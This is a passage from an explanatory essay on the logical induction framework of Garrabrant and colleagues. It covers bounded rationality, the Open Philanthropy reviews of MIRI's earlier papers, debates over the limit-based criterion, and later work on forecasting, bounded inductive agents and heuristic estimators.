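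The drawback of this solution is that the criterion guarantees nothing about the probabilities a reasoner has today. Elga and Rayo show why such a guarantee is hard to formulate. Obvious steps can be chained into long proofs, so a reasoner whose probabilities respect every obvious implication must also respect the unobvious ones. For example, if each sentence in a chain of 100 obviously implies the next, the reasoner can't consider the first more probable than the last.

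A logical inductor escapes this on any given day because its prices may contain small errors. If each of the 99 steps in the chain is off by one cent, the first sentence can be priced at 99 cents and the last at zero. In the limit the errors disappear and the prices respect every implication in the chain. That is acceptable for a reasoner with unlimited time, but determining which errors are excusable on a given day requires a different theory.

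### Who has to save time

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that philosophers need computational complexity to understand logical uncertainty, because someone may be able to work out far more in principle than in a reasonable number of steps. Garrabrant and colleagues say this argument helped inspire them to limit the bookie to polynomial time. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also discussed markets whose traders have limited computing resources.

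Research on bounded rationality usually assumes that the reasoner is limited. The economist Herbert Simon studied people who stop searching when they find an option that is good enough, because finding the best one would take too long. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who worked on AI, treated each calculation as an action whose benefit must be weighed against the time it takes. Suppose a navigation program expects one route to take 30 minutes and another to take 32. One more minute of calculation has a 25% chance of showing that the second route takes only 24. The calculation would save 1.5 minutes of travel on average and take one minute, so the program should do it. If the chance were 10%, the average saving would be only 0.6 minutes, so the program should skip the calculation.

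The logical induction criterion does not penalize computing time. Two programs that output the same prices are equally good by this criterion, even if one takes a minute to compute each day's prices and the other takes a thousand years. The "days" only number the price lists and have no fixed length. A logical inductor must also do more computing than any of the traders it has to withstand, so the tighter limit on computing applies to the traders, who play the role of the bookie.

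Garrabrant and colleagues reasonably describe logical uncertainty as closely related to bounded rationality. Their theory explains how a reasoner can have sensible probabilities without knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs, which any theory of bounded rationality needs. But it is a theory of bounded rationality only in this sense. It lets a reasoner give each possible value of Savage's digit of pi a probability of 10%, but it doesn't address the other half of his complaint, which is whether computing the digit is worth the money.

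An example from Elga and Rayo shows what logical induction adds to standard decision theory and what it leaves out. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within reach. In standard decision theory he is already certain of the answer, so he gains nothing by looking. If he has the kind of uncertainty that logical induction allows, ordinary reasoning about expected benefit leads him to look. But if there is no note and Watson has an hour, he has to decide which part of the problem to think about first, and the logical induction criterion doesn't help him. Elga and Rayo's own theory addresses this by applying the rule of maximising expected benefit to the choice of what to attend to next.

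### Different relatives for a different conference

The TARK paper keeps the long paper's references to Gaifman, Adams, Good, Savage, Hacking, Eells and Aaronson. It drops Markov logic networks and the work of Simon, Russell and the economist Ariel Rubinstein. It also drops the work on reasoning from inconsistent databases by Matthias Thimm and others, which the long paper calls perhaps the closest to its own. It cites Hutter and colleagues only as advocates of non-dogmatism. It omits the Sawin–Demski theorem, so a newcomer would not learn why Garrabrant and colleagues did not use the Hutter distribution.

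The earlier work that most resembles the market itself is from 2012, when Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used a prediction market to design a learning algorithm. In its simplest form, such a market works like a forecaster that averages experts, with the bettors' money as the weights. Suppose two bettors have $50 each and give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The price is 70 cents. If each divides all her money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to her probabilities and the event happens, they end up with about $36 and $64, and the price of a similar event rises to about 76 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of this idea to every sentence in a formal language. The TARK paper uses the same stock market analogy but doesn't mention this work either.

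The TARK paper adds a paragraph on epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. The long paper's related work section mentions epistemic logic only in a closing list of neglected fields. Epistemic logicians typically use a belief operator, a symbol that turns a sentence A into "the agent believes A". In Jaakko Hintikka's classic model, someone believes A if A is true in every world she considers possible. This makes her logically omniscient, because every logical consequence of A is also true in those worlds, so she believes it too.

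In 1975 Hintikka proposed adding impossible worlds, in which A can be true while some consequence of A is false. Skipper and Bjerring argue this leads to a dilemma. If the impossible worlds obey some weaker logic, the person is omniscient about that logic instead. If they obey no logic, she need not draw even the simplest conclusion.

The TARK paper adds three works on how such a person's beliefs change: Kurt Konolige's *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983), a 2014 paper by Fernando Velázquez-Quesada on implicit and explicit beliefs, and a 2016 paper by Philippe Balbiani, David Fernández-Duque and Emiliano Lorini on agents with limited resources. The TARK paper therefore still covers bounded reasoners, but it cites logicians who study the steps of reasoning in place of the economists and AI researchers who studied the resources that reasoning takes.

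Garrabrant and colleagues say that they differ from these logicians by using first-order logic and self-reference in place of belief operators. A logical inductor is a program, and arithmetic can describe what programs do, so "the price of A on day 12 is above 50 cents" is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic with its own price. This kind of self-reference can lead to paradoxes such as "I do not believe this sentence", which Garrabrant and colleagues address by treating belief as a matter of degree, as with the prices near 50 cents for sentences like χ.

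The paper also acknowledges as a disadvantage that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". A logic of belief change can model a person who believes A and "if A then B", takes one step of reasoning and then believes B. When a logical inductor learns the same two facts, the price of B moves because many traders change their orders and MarketMaker searches for new prices, so nobody can identify a single step that caused the change. This difference seems more important than the one about belief operators, because it means that logical induction evaluates a long record of beliefs and explains very little about any single inference.

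Garrabrant and colleagues do not say why they changed the list. They probably chose the additions, like the theorems, with the TARK audience in mind, since reviewers there may have expected a comparison with epistemic logic. The audience explains the omissions less well, because its economists would have known the names of Simon and Rubinstein. Lack of space is a more likely reason for the omissions, and the authors may also have seen little point in linking their work to theories of efficient thinking when their own algorithm is so inefficient.

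## What reviewers and critics said

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research among other causes, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Its staff found the research hard to judge, so they asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and had experts review them. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on unbounded delays, a draft by Kosoy on optimal predictors, and an unpublished "Result 5", which was logical induction.

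Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers of MIRI's written papers. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also reviewed each paper. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so none of the external reviewers assessed it. MIRI instead presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a program officer, and both wrote reviews for Open Philanthropy.

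Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains neither of those two reviews. It covers *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on unbounded delays, and a third paper on proof-checking software. The public reviews are therefore evidence about the two predecessors of logical induction, not about the criterion itself.

### Six reviews of the two earlier papers

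Only the internal reviewers, who were Open Philanthropy's advisers, had to rate how promising the work was for AI safety.

| Paper | Reviewer | Praise | Doubts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Inductive Coherence* | External 1 | Clear writing, theorems that seem correct | Unclear why these properties matter; very slow | None |
| *Inductive Coherence* | External 2 | A defensible approach | No natural examples where it beats older methods | None |
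| *Inductive Coherence* | Internal | Better written than most conference papers | Concerns the limit; no deep insight to reuse | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" |
| Unbounded delays | External 1 | New results | Gaps in the proofs; very strong assumptions | None |
| Unbounded delays | External 2 | A novel problem, mostly well written | Adds very little; a graduate student could do it in a day or two | None |
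| Unbounded delays | Internal | An interesting topic, reasonable technical quality | Too little technical contribution | "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" |

The first external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was enthusiastic about the general area but thought the authors had "no real computer science sensibilities". Several of the reviewer's doubts also apply to logical induction. Someone who has to decide soon will use an early answer from the program, and nothing guarantees that this answer is close to the final one. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program could determine how close it is, and Garrabrant and colleagues later proved something very similar about logical inductors. The reviewer also asked whether the final probability of an independent sentence corresponds to any useful kind of uncertainty.

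The internal reviewer of the same paper expected stronger results from studying a real system, such as the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it recognises a position as winning, it should also recognise as winning any position from which it can move there, which is a kind of coherence. The reviewer was more interested to learn that MIRI had a second notion of good reasoning that it could not reconcile with the first, and could imagine work on reconciling them leading somewhere. Logical induction came out of that work, so this lukewarm review was more encouraging than its rating suggests.

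Reviewers were more critical of the paper on unbounded delays. The first external reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, though they looked repairable. For example, the proof applied an inequality that holds for fixed numbers to a number that depends on chance. The reviewer also called it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in a theory about limited computing power.

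Nate Soares, who co-wrote the long paper with four others and was then MIRI's executive director, answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He admitted that the proof was "a bit lax" and pointed to clarifications that Jessica Taylor had since uploaded. Before the reviews came in, he had predicted that he would be surprised if a reviewer claimed outright error.

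The authors seem to have the stronger argument on two technical points. The same external reviewer asked why they had not used the exponentially weighted average, a standard forecasting method. Soares replied that the method fails on their coin example. In a common version of the method, an expert's weight shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each unit of error. In the run described earlier, the gambler who always bets on heads has a total error of 111 after four coins, and the perfect forecaster has 277.75. The gambler's weight is therefore larger than the forecaster's by a factor of e to the power 166.75, which is more than 10⁷². As a result, the method predicts heads with near certainty for all 10,000 uses of the next coin.

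The second external reviewer objected that the perfect forecaster has a lower average error than the gambler over all possible tosses. This is true, since the gambler's expected error after four coins is 555.5. But a forecaster sees only one sequence of tosses, and in that sequence the gambler can have a much lower error.

Soares agreed with nearly all of the second external review and wrote that neither paper was "particularly compelling on its own". He thought they were valuable because combining them was surprisingly difficult, and that difficulty had led to logical induction. He also accepted that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples. He took the method's doubly exponential running time mainly to mean that it was computable, which he counted as progress because earlier ideals of induction were not.

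### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It made a notable exception for the proof-checking paper, and Kosoy's draft received mixed reviews. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

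Open Philanthropy gave several reasons to treat this verdict with caution. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. Christiano, who had thought about such topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made progress. Soares had put the chance of a "good" external review at 20% for *Inductive Coherence* and 8% for the other paper. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy reserved judgement until it could review a written version.

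Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) dates the renewal to October 2017 and gives the amount as $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier grant per year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom other machine learning researchers generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research.

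Its other main reason, unrelated to logical induction, was that it had made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher or report the arguments in the review. It wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical about the value of MIRI's research, but that it was now more confident the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. This is a weaker endorsement than the size of the grant might suggest. Still, one strong expert who reviewed logical induction itself was much more impressed than the reviewers of the earlier papers had been.

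### Mathematicians discuss the paper

A week after the long paper appeared, Qiaochu Yuan introduced it on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) hoped the paper would help explain the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians use. For example, before testing whether a large number N is prime, a mathematician might give it a probability of about 1/ln N, which is about 0.4% for a number with 100 digits.

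The philosopher David Corfield, who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, offered an example of old evidence. A woman is 50% sure of a formula she has worked out for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out to her that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of the ring, but not that her formula would produce it. If she had assigned a 10% probability to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, her confidence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. What she learned is a logical fact, which a logically omniscient reasoner would already know.

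Corfield was less satisfied with how the paper handled the search for relevant evidence. He thought mathematicians rely heavily on analogies when deciding what to believe and what to try, and he wanted an account of this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor, replied that a logical inductor does detect analogies in one sense. Suppose a program can quickly write out two lists of hard sentences, one about knots and one about prime numbers, and the nth sentences on the two lists are usually both true or both false. The inductor's prices for each pair will then approach each other, except where it has found a better way to predict the difference.

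The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and argued more generally that if mathematicians follow some procedure when they make creative leaps, then presumably a polynomial-time program could use it to trade, and the inductor would have to become at least as accurate as they are. This seems right if such a program exists, but it does not explain what the procedure is, which is what Corfield wanted to know. Yuan answered that this was probably a question for cognitive science, and that the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason.

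Two better-known mathematicians, John Baez and Terence Tao, also commented. Baez recommended the economists' work on bounded rationality, since a realistic theory has to account for the resources that reasoning uses. Soares was hopeful that logical induction would lead to such a theory, and listed how to choose which computations to run as an open problem. Tao gave no opinion of logical induction, but mentioned a different approach to logical uncertainty by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which he said did not yet have much of a rigorous framework.

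Public assessments by named academics seem rare, and none of these comments amounts to a review. Shulman noted that he had not read how the algorithm works. Talks outside MIRI show interest in the work but are no substitute for published assessments. In February 2018, for example, Adrià Garriga Alonso gave a 90-minute seminar on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, in a series called Engineering Safe AI. In his abstract, he listed the paper's main results in nearly its own words and promised to discuss what they imply for AI alignment.

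### Guarantees without dates

The most detailed public criticism came from the blogger nostalgebraist. A link to it on MIRI's forum, titled *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, started a long argument there. Nostalgebraist accepted the theorems but objected to the logical induction criterion, because it considers only whether a trader can make unlimited profits from a market and ignores how long the market takes to correct the mistake the trader is exploiting.

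Each good property of a logical inductor holds to within a given margin from some day onward. But there may be no single day by which all of them hold, because new traders keep joining. On any given day, the trader that enforces a particular property may not have started trading yet.

Nostalgebraist compared two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve at each guess to make a better one. The other method lists all fractions in an arbitrary order and tries them one by one. Both eventually get arbitrarily close to the answer (given some conditions on the curve), so both satisfy a criterion that depends only on the limit, even though only Newton's method is useful.

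He also imagined a version of LIA that stops adding traders once it has 3↑³3 of them, the tower of more than seven trillion threes from the Benford test. That version would lose all the guarantees of the criterion, but nobody alive would ever see a difference in its prices. Conversely, anyone can change a logical inductor's prices arbitrarily on finitely many days, and it still meets the criterion.

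Kosoy replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the limit. She regarded LIA as a proof that certain goals are achievable and never expected a practical algorithm. Bayesian forecasters also take longer to learn hypotheses that started with a low probability. This is unavoidable, because nobody can distinguish two hypotheses before their predictions first differ.

Another participant found the comparison too generous. An algorithm that takes n¹² steps is slow but gives some hope of a practical one, whereas an exponential-time algorithm gives none if the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Logical induction seemed to be in an even worse position, since no program can calculate how long to wait for its answers.

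The best reply, from a researcher who was using logical induction in other work, explained why no logical inductor could guarantee a day after which no trader will ever increase its money by more than 1%. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 hard sentences is true and nothing distinguishes them yet. The inductor prices each at about a tenth of a cent. One of the infinitely many traders has the true sentence written into its program, buys it, and multiplies its stake by 1,000. Similar sets of sentences will keep turning up, so the guarantee would require logical omniscience.

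LIA does, however, limit each trader's total winnings. As calculated earlier, trader 3 with a $5 budget can never win as much as $768. If this trader gains 10 cents every time the market makes a certain mistake, the market makes that mistake fewer than 7,680 times. Learning theorists call this a mistake bound, and it limits how many mistakes the market makes but not when it makes them.

This answers part of the objection by showing that LIA's guarantees, unlike the criterion alone, have some content before the limit. But for most traders the bound is too large to matter. Garrabrant and colleagues had conceded the practical side of the criticism before anyone made it. MIRI described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)" on the day it announced the paper, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves proved that the waiting times are uncomputable. Nostalgebraist's main point was that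 the criterion might be the wrong standard for judging a reasoner, which they had not conceded.

### All traders, in any order

A related complaint was that LIA succeeds by brute force, like a robot author that writes out every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order. The robot would eventually produce every great novel, but people would learn nothing about how to write from it.

Kosoy answered that the order need not be arbitrary. One can list traders by the length of their programs and give the shorter ones more money, as Solomonoff induction gives shorter hypotheses more weight, because simple patterns are more likely to be useful. She said she didn't know whether the choice of programming language would then affect prices much. In Solomonoff induction, that choice has only a limited effect.

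Nostalgebraist found this idea interesting but thought it supported his case. He compared it with fitting a polynomial to data. A standard method starts with simple curves and allows more complicated ones only when there are enough data to justify them. If curves of degree 900 came before straight lines, the method would still find the best curve eventually, but it would be useless in practice. The success of a fast version of LIA would therefore depend on the choice of traders and their order, which the criterion doesn't specify. This seems correct, and it fits the experiment that the long paper proposes, which begins by choosing a small collection of fast traders.

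The researcher who had defended the criterion agreed with much of this, saying that practical algorithms would probably not look much like LIA because prices at which nobody wants to trade are very hard to find. The researcher also found the long paper's comparison of LIA to methods for combining experts confusing, and saw the traders as simply a list of the patterns that the inductor can learn.

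Another critic argued that the new idea is the market itself, which runs forever, admits every computable strategy, and would work for any kind of asset. In this critic's view, attaching prices to sentences misleadingly suggests that a price is the probability that the sentence is true. For an independent sentence about whole numbers, the price is closer to the probability that the sentence holds in a randomly chosen model of the axioms, which may not be the ordinary whole numbers. The first external reviewer raised a similar question about independent sentences. Logical induction does not solve this problem, but the Sawin–Demski theorem suggests that any computable method would have some version of it.

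### A final state that fails the test

The TARK paper had already conceded that a logical inductor's updates are "not very transparent". One commenter was troubled instead by the result, mentioned earlier, that a market would fail the criterion if it always used a logical inductor's final prices. A trader could then make unlimited gains against the beliefs that the inductor is working towards.

Demski found the result puzzling but "far from damning". The worry depends on the idea that updates should lead to a state of maximal knowledge. He pointed out that logical inductors fit this idea in another way, because they come to trust their future prices more than their present ones. He also described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that does allow constant prices. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher in the field, had done most of the work on the proof.

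The two criteria differ for a market that only has to handle one deductive process, because such a market can have the right final prices built in from the start. Demski called this simple foreknowledge. A single method that has to produce good prices for every possible deductive process can't have all the answers built in, so it has to learn. According to Demski, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one.

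If so, the original criterion is too strict only in cases that hardly involve learning, and the objection is much weaker. Demski concluded that the long paper should have defined logical induction for all deductive processes at once. But he was citing the theorem from memory, warned that it might need further technical assumptions, and later confirmed that he had not written it up.

### The connection to AI safety

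The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* argued that the paper confused strength with safety. A system can be perfectly safe even if it fails to notice a pattern, provided it remains suitably unsure. Perfect reasoning in the limit doesn't rule out danger today, because the system may be certain of something it has not proved. Both points apply to logical inductors.

This reviewer gave Q-learning as an example of more useful research. In Q-learning, a program estimates the value of each action and takes the highest estimate as the value it will get. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so the program overestimates how well it will do. Double Q-learning corrects this known fault in real systems by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to judge its value.

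Soares agreed such research was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He did not think advanced AI would be based on logic either. He used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying reasoning with too little time to work everything out. He also argued that if an ideal method fails, shortcuts that approximate it will probably fail too.

He also described the whole AI problem as one of logical uncertainty. In his description, a function takes an AI system's next action and outputs how good the world would be as a result. The system has to find an action that makes the output large, but it can't calculate the function exactly, so it needs sensible guesses about it. This explains why a theory of such guesses would be relevant, but it doesn't show that a theory about the limit would make any particular system safer, which is what the internal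 reviewers had asked for. The reviewer of the paper on delays accepted that better theory probably makes systems safer in general, but preferred to build systems that still behave well when their assumptions are wrong.

Soares attributed the disagreement to his being more pessimistic than Open Philanthropy's advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems use deep learning, so that condition looks much closer to being met, and basic research like MIRI's has not changed the direction of the field.

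## How later research used or replaced the criterion

In the TARK paper, Garrabrant and colleagues called logical induction "a partial solution" to the problem of logical non-omniscience. Some later researchers kept the betting but used it for other purposes, such as predicting observations or making decisions. Others wanted something a market does not provide, such as an account of how a good argument should change a probability.

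### Forecasting part of the world

The first substantial reuse, within a year of the long paper, was Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), which applied the market to ordinary prediction instead of logic. A forecaster sees an endless sequence of observations, one at a time, and after each one assigns probabilities to everything that could follow.

Most methods for this task start from a list of complete hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible future. A Bayesian forecaster does well if one of its hypotheses is true, but the world is usually more complicated than any hypothesis a forecaster can hold. Other methods are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis whatever happens, but the guarantee usually covers only short-term forecasts.

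Kosoy's alternative is the *incomplete model*, a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose the observations are pairs of bits in which the second bit always repeats the first, but the first bits may follow no pattern that the forecaster could learn. The incomplete model "each second bit repeats the first" contains every distribution for which that is true, regardless of how the first bits are distributed.

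Another of her examples is a noisy sensor with three possible readings, 0, 1 and 2. With probability 30% the reading is random, whatever the state of the world, so each reading always has a probability of at least 10%. If the forecaster gives the reading 2 a probability of only 4%, a gambler can buy shares in it for 4 cents each that are worth at least 10 cents on average. After buying 1,000 shares, the gambler has spent $40 and can expect at least $100 back. A similar bet exists whenever a forecast lies outside an incomplete model, by a theorem about convex sets.

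As in LIA, the forecaster chooses its forecasts to counter the gamblers' combined bets, so the forecasts can't stay outside a true model forever. Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster converges, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the real process satisfies. In the example with pairs, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the next pair will match and that the pair ten places later will too.

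The method extends the sleeping experts that Garrabrant used in 2015. An expert that wakes only for second bits could handle the pairs, but it has to give a full prediction whenever it is awake. An incomplete model can predict that the next number from 0 to 3 will be odd without choosing between 1 and 3.

Kosoy lists several ways her forecasters differ from logical inductors. Her observations can be random, while a deductive process is deterministic. Her forecasts are probability distributions instead of prices for a finite list of sentences, so expected values need no special treatment. But she leaves out computing time, and remarks that a forecaster is always more complex than the models on its list. The paper therefore shows that the market works outside logic, but not that a reasoner with limited computing time, the kind it was invented for, could use it there.

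### From prices to choices

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) asked how reasoners with limited computing power should act. The paper appeared in the TARK proceedings six years after the short account of logical induction did. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory in which an agent that repeatedly faces such choices learns to take the 0.6.

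The obvious plan is to take a logical inductor's probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Oesterheld and colleagues say that this fails because the agent has to judge actions it does not take. They illustrate the general difficulty with a choice between two options:

- Option A pays 0.5.
- Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A on this problem, and 0 otherwise.

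A logically omniscient agent that knew it would choose A would know that B yields 1, so it would choose B. If it knew that it would choose B, it would know that B yields 0, so it would choose A. A logical inductor avoids the contradiction by being unsure what the agent will choose. But once it learns that the agent almost always takes A, it has almost no evidence about what happens when the agent takes B, and the criterion hardly constrains its beliefs about that case. The agent could collect evidence by occasionally choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require that.

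They replaced traders with *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent itself also makes a choice and an estimate of its reward in each round. It counts as a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

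Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new, remote digit of pi and a guaranteed reward x, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed reward and promises exactly x. Since the reward always matches the promise, the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If no fast method can predict the digits, the average reward in this hypothesis's tests is 0.5, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 as well. The same argument works for 0.499 or any other value below 0.5.

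The agent's estimates must therefore approach 0.5 or x, whichever is higher, and the first condition requires it to receive that much on average. In nearly every round, it must therefore take the digit if x is below 0.5 and the certain reward if x is above 0.5. This argument doesn't require working out what the other option would have yielded. For the same reason, a BRIA learns to choose A in the self-referential problem, since following a hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.5 always yields the promised reward.

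### An auction instead of a search

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is lower. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so its balance is soon too low to win. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which lets it try again at longer and longer intervals.

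*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) compares this design with market-based reinforcement learning, which John Holland began with his "bucket brigade" for rule-based systems. It also interprets the BRIA criterion and the logical induction criterion as exact versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that nobody can consistently beat the market.

The auction takes much less computation than LIA's search for prices, because finding the highest bid is easy. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the BRIA exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. It can't run within the same limit, because a hypothesis could then calculate the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. As long as its estimate stayed below 1, the agent would reject this hypothesis in every round and never test it.

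But the agent can learn slowly even when the auction is fast. In the paper's example allowance scheme, hypothesis i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 reliably earns 0.4 and hypothesis 100 could earn 0.5. If hypothesis 100 starts with nothing, it can't bid more than 0.4 until about round 10¹⁷³⁷.

Dividing by the square root of n instead of n also satisfies the rules, and it cuts the wait to about 4 million rounds. The agent can then overestimate its rewards by more, but the average overestimate is still below 0.002 after 4 million rounds. The waiting time therefore depends greatly on a detail that the criterion leaves open, much as critics had said of logical induction. But a designer can calculate how long a hypothesis needs to accumulate enough to cover a given bid.

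Oesterheld and colleagues also studied games between two BRIAs. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does, so standard theory predicts that both defect. Yet two BRIAs can settle on cooperation in nearly every round, even though each tries to maximize only its reward in the current round. This can happen if both use the same rounds to test hypotheses that recommend defecting. Those tests then yield only 1/3, so the hypotheses' promises of a higher reward appear false.

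The theorem makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. Two BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee on its own (1/3 in this game), so they could also end up defecting almost all the time.

A BRIA estimates rewards and does not have to assign probabilities to sentences, so its criterion implies nothing like coherence. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could imply a similar property. They also conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that makes pseudorandom choices.

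### What an argument is worth

Paul Christiano, who had reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy in 2016, later took a different approach with two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the twin prime conjecture. A number near 10,000 is prime with probability 1/ln(10,000), or about 11%. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true about 1.2% of the time, so there should be about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100.

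The two are not quite independent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The range contains four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091, which is more than expected but could easily be chance. The expected number of pairs grows without limit as the range grows, so the argument supports the conjecture.

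Further facts can overturn such an argument. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, until one notices that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues call the default assumption the *presumption of independence*. If nothing is known about how two events are related, one multiplies their probabilities and revises the result if a connection turns up.

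They want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and any set of arguments about it and outputs a best guess. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and give estimates that add up correctly. They know of no estimator with all the properties on their list.

A small circuit shows the difficulty. It has three random input bits and a few logic gates, and its final gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Each earlier gate seems to output 1 with probability 3/8, so an estimator that treats them as independent gives the final gate a 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%, chance of outputting 1. The correct figure is 25%, because the two earlier gates share an input. A good estimator would correct its answer when someone pointed out the shared input, even in circuits far too large to check case by case.

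Christiano and colleagues explain why logical induction does not give them this. A logical inductor would eventually learn to trust heuristic arguments after seeing many of them make good predictions. But it would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone had shown it the argument above. They compare a logical inductor to a neural network that has learned to predict which mathematical statements are true. They want to understand what such a network has learned, while logical induction describes a way of learning it. The philosopher David Corfield had raised a similar complaint about analogies in 2016.

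The criticism is fair, but heuristic estimators have a limitation too. Their probabilities account for bad luck but not, as Christiano and colleagues note, for the chance that somebody will find an overlooked connection. For example, the basic argument gives probability 1 to the claim that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The equation has none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones. Someone betting on the next such claim would want to know how often arguments of this kind fail, which a logical inductor would learn.

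A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), brings the two approaches somewhat closer by adding the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates for some kind of quantity were predictably too low by 2, it should already have added 2. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit, because a trader could profit from a lasting error that a fast program can predict.

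### Philosophers on the same problem

Some philosophers continued to work on logical omniscience after 2017 without using logical induction. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) builds on Hacking's idea of personal possibility and does not cite Garrabrant and colleagues. Schwarz, writing in 2026, does not mention them either. Two examples can't represent a whole discipline, but Pettigrew's theory is close enough to logical induction for a comparison to be useful.

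In both theories, a reasoner starts with many possible worlds and rules some out as she learns. In logical induction, only the deductive process can rule out worlds, while Pettigrew also allows testimony, insight and ordinary observation to do so. Suppose a person has probabilities for three sentences, A, B and C, and C is in fact "A or B". Before she looks at how C is built, all eight combinations of truth values are possible for her, and any three probabilities are rational.

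Once she sees what C means, only four combinations remain. If A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.3, C's probability must be between 0.6 and 0.9. If she also learns that A and B can't both be true, three combinations remain and C's probability must be 0.9. Pettigrew derives these limits from a Dutch book argument in which a bet counts as a sure loss only if it loses in every world she has not ruled out.

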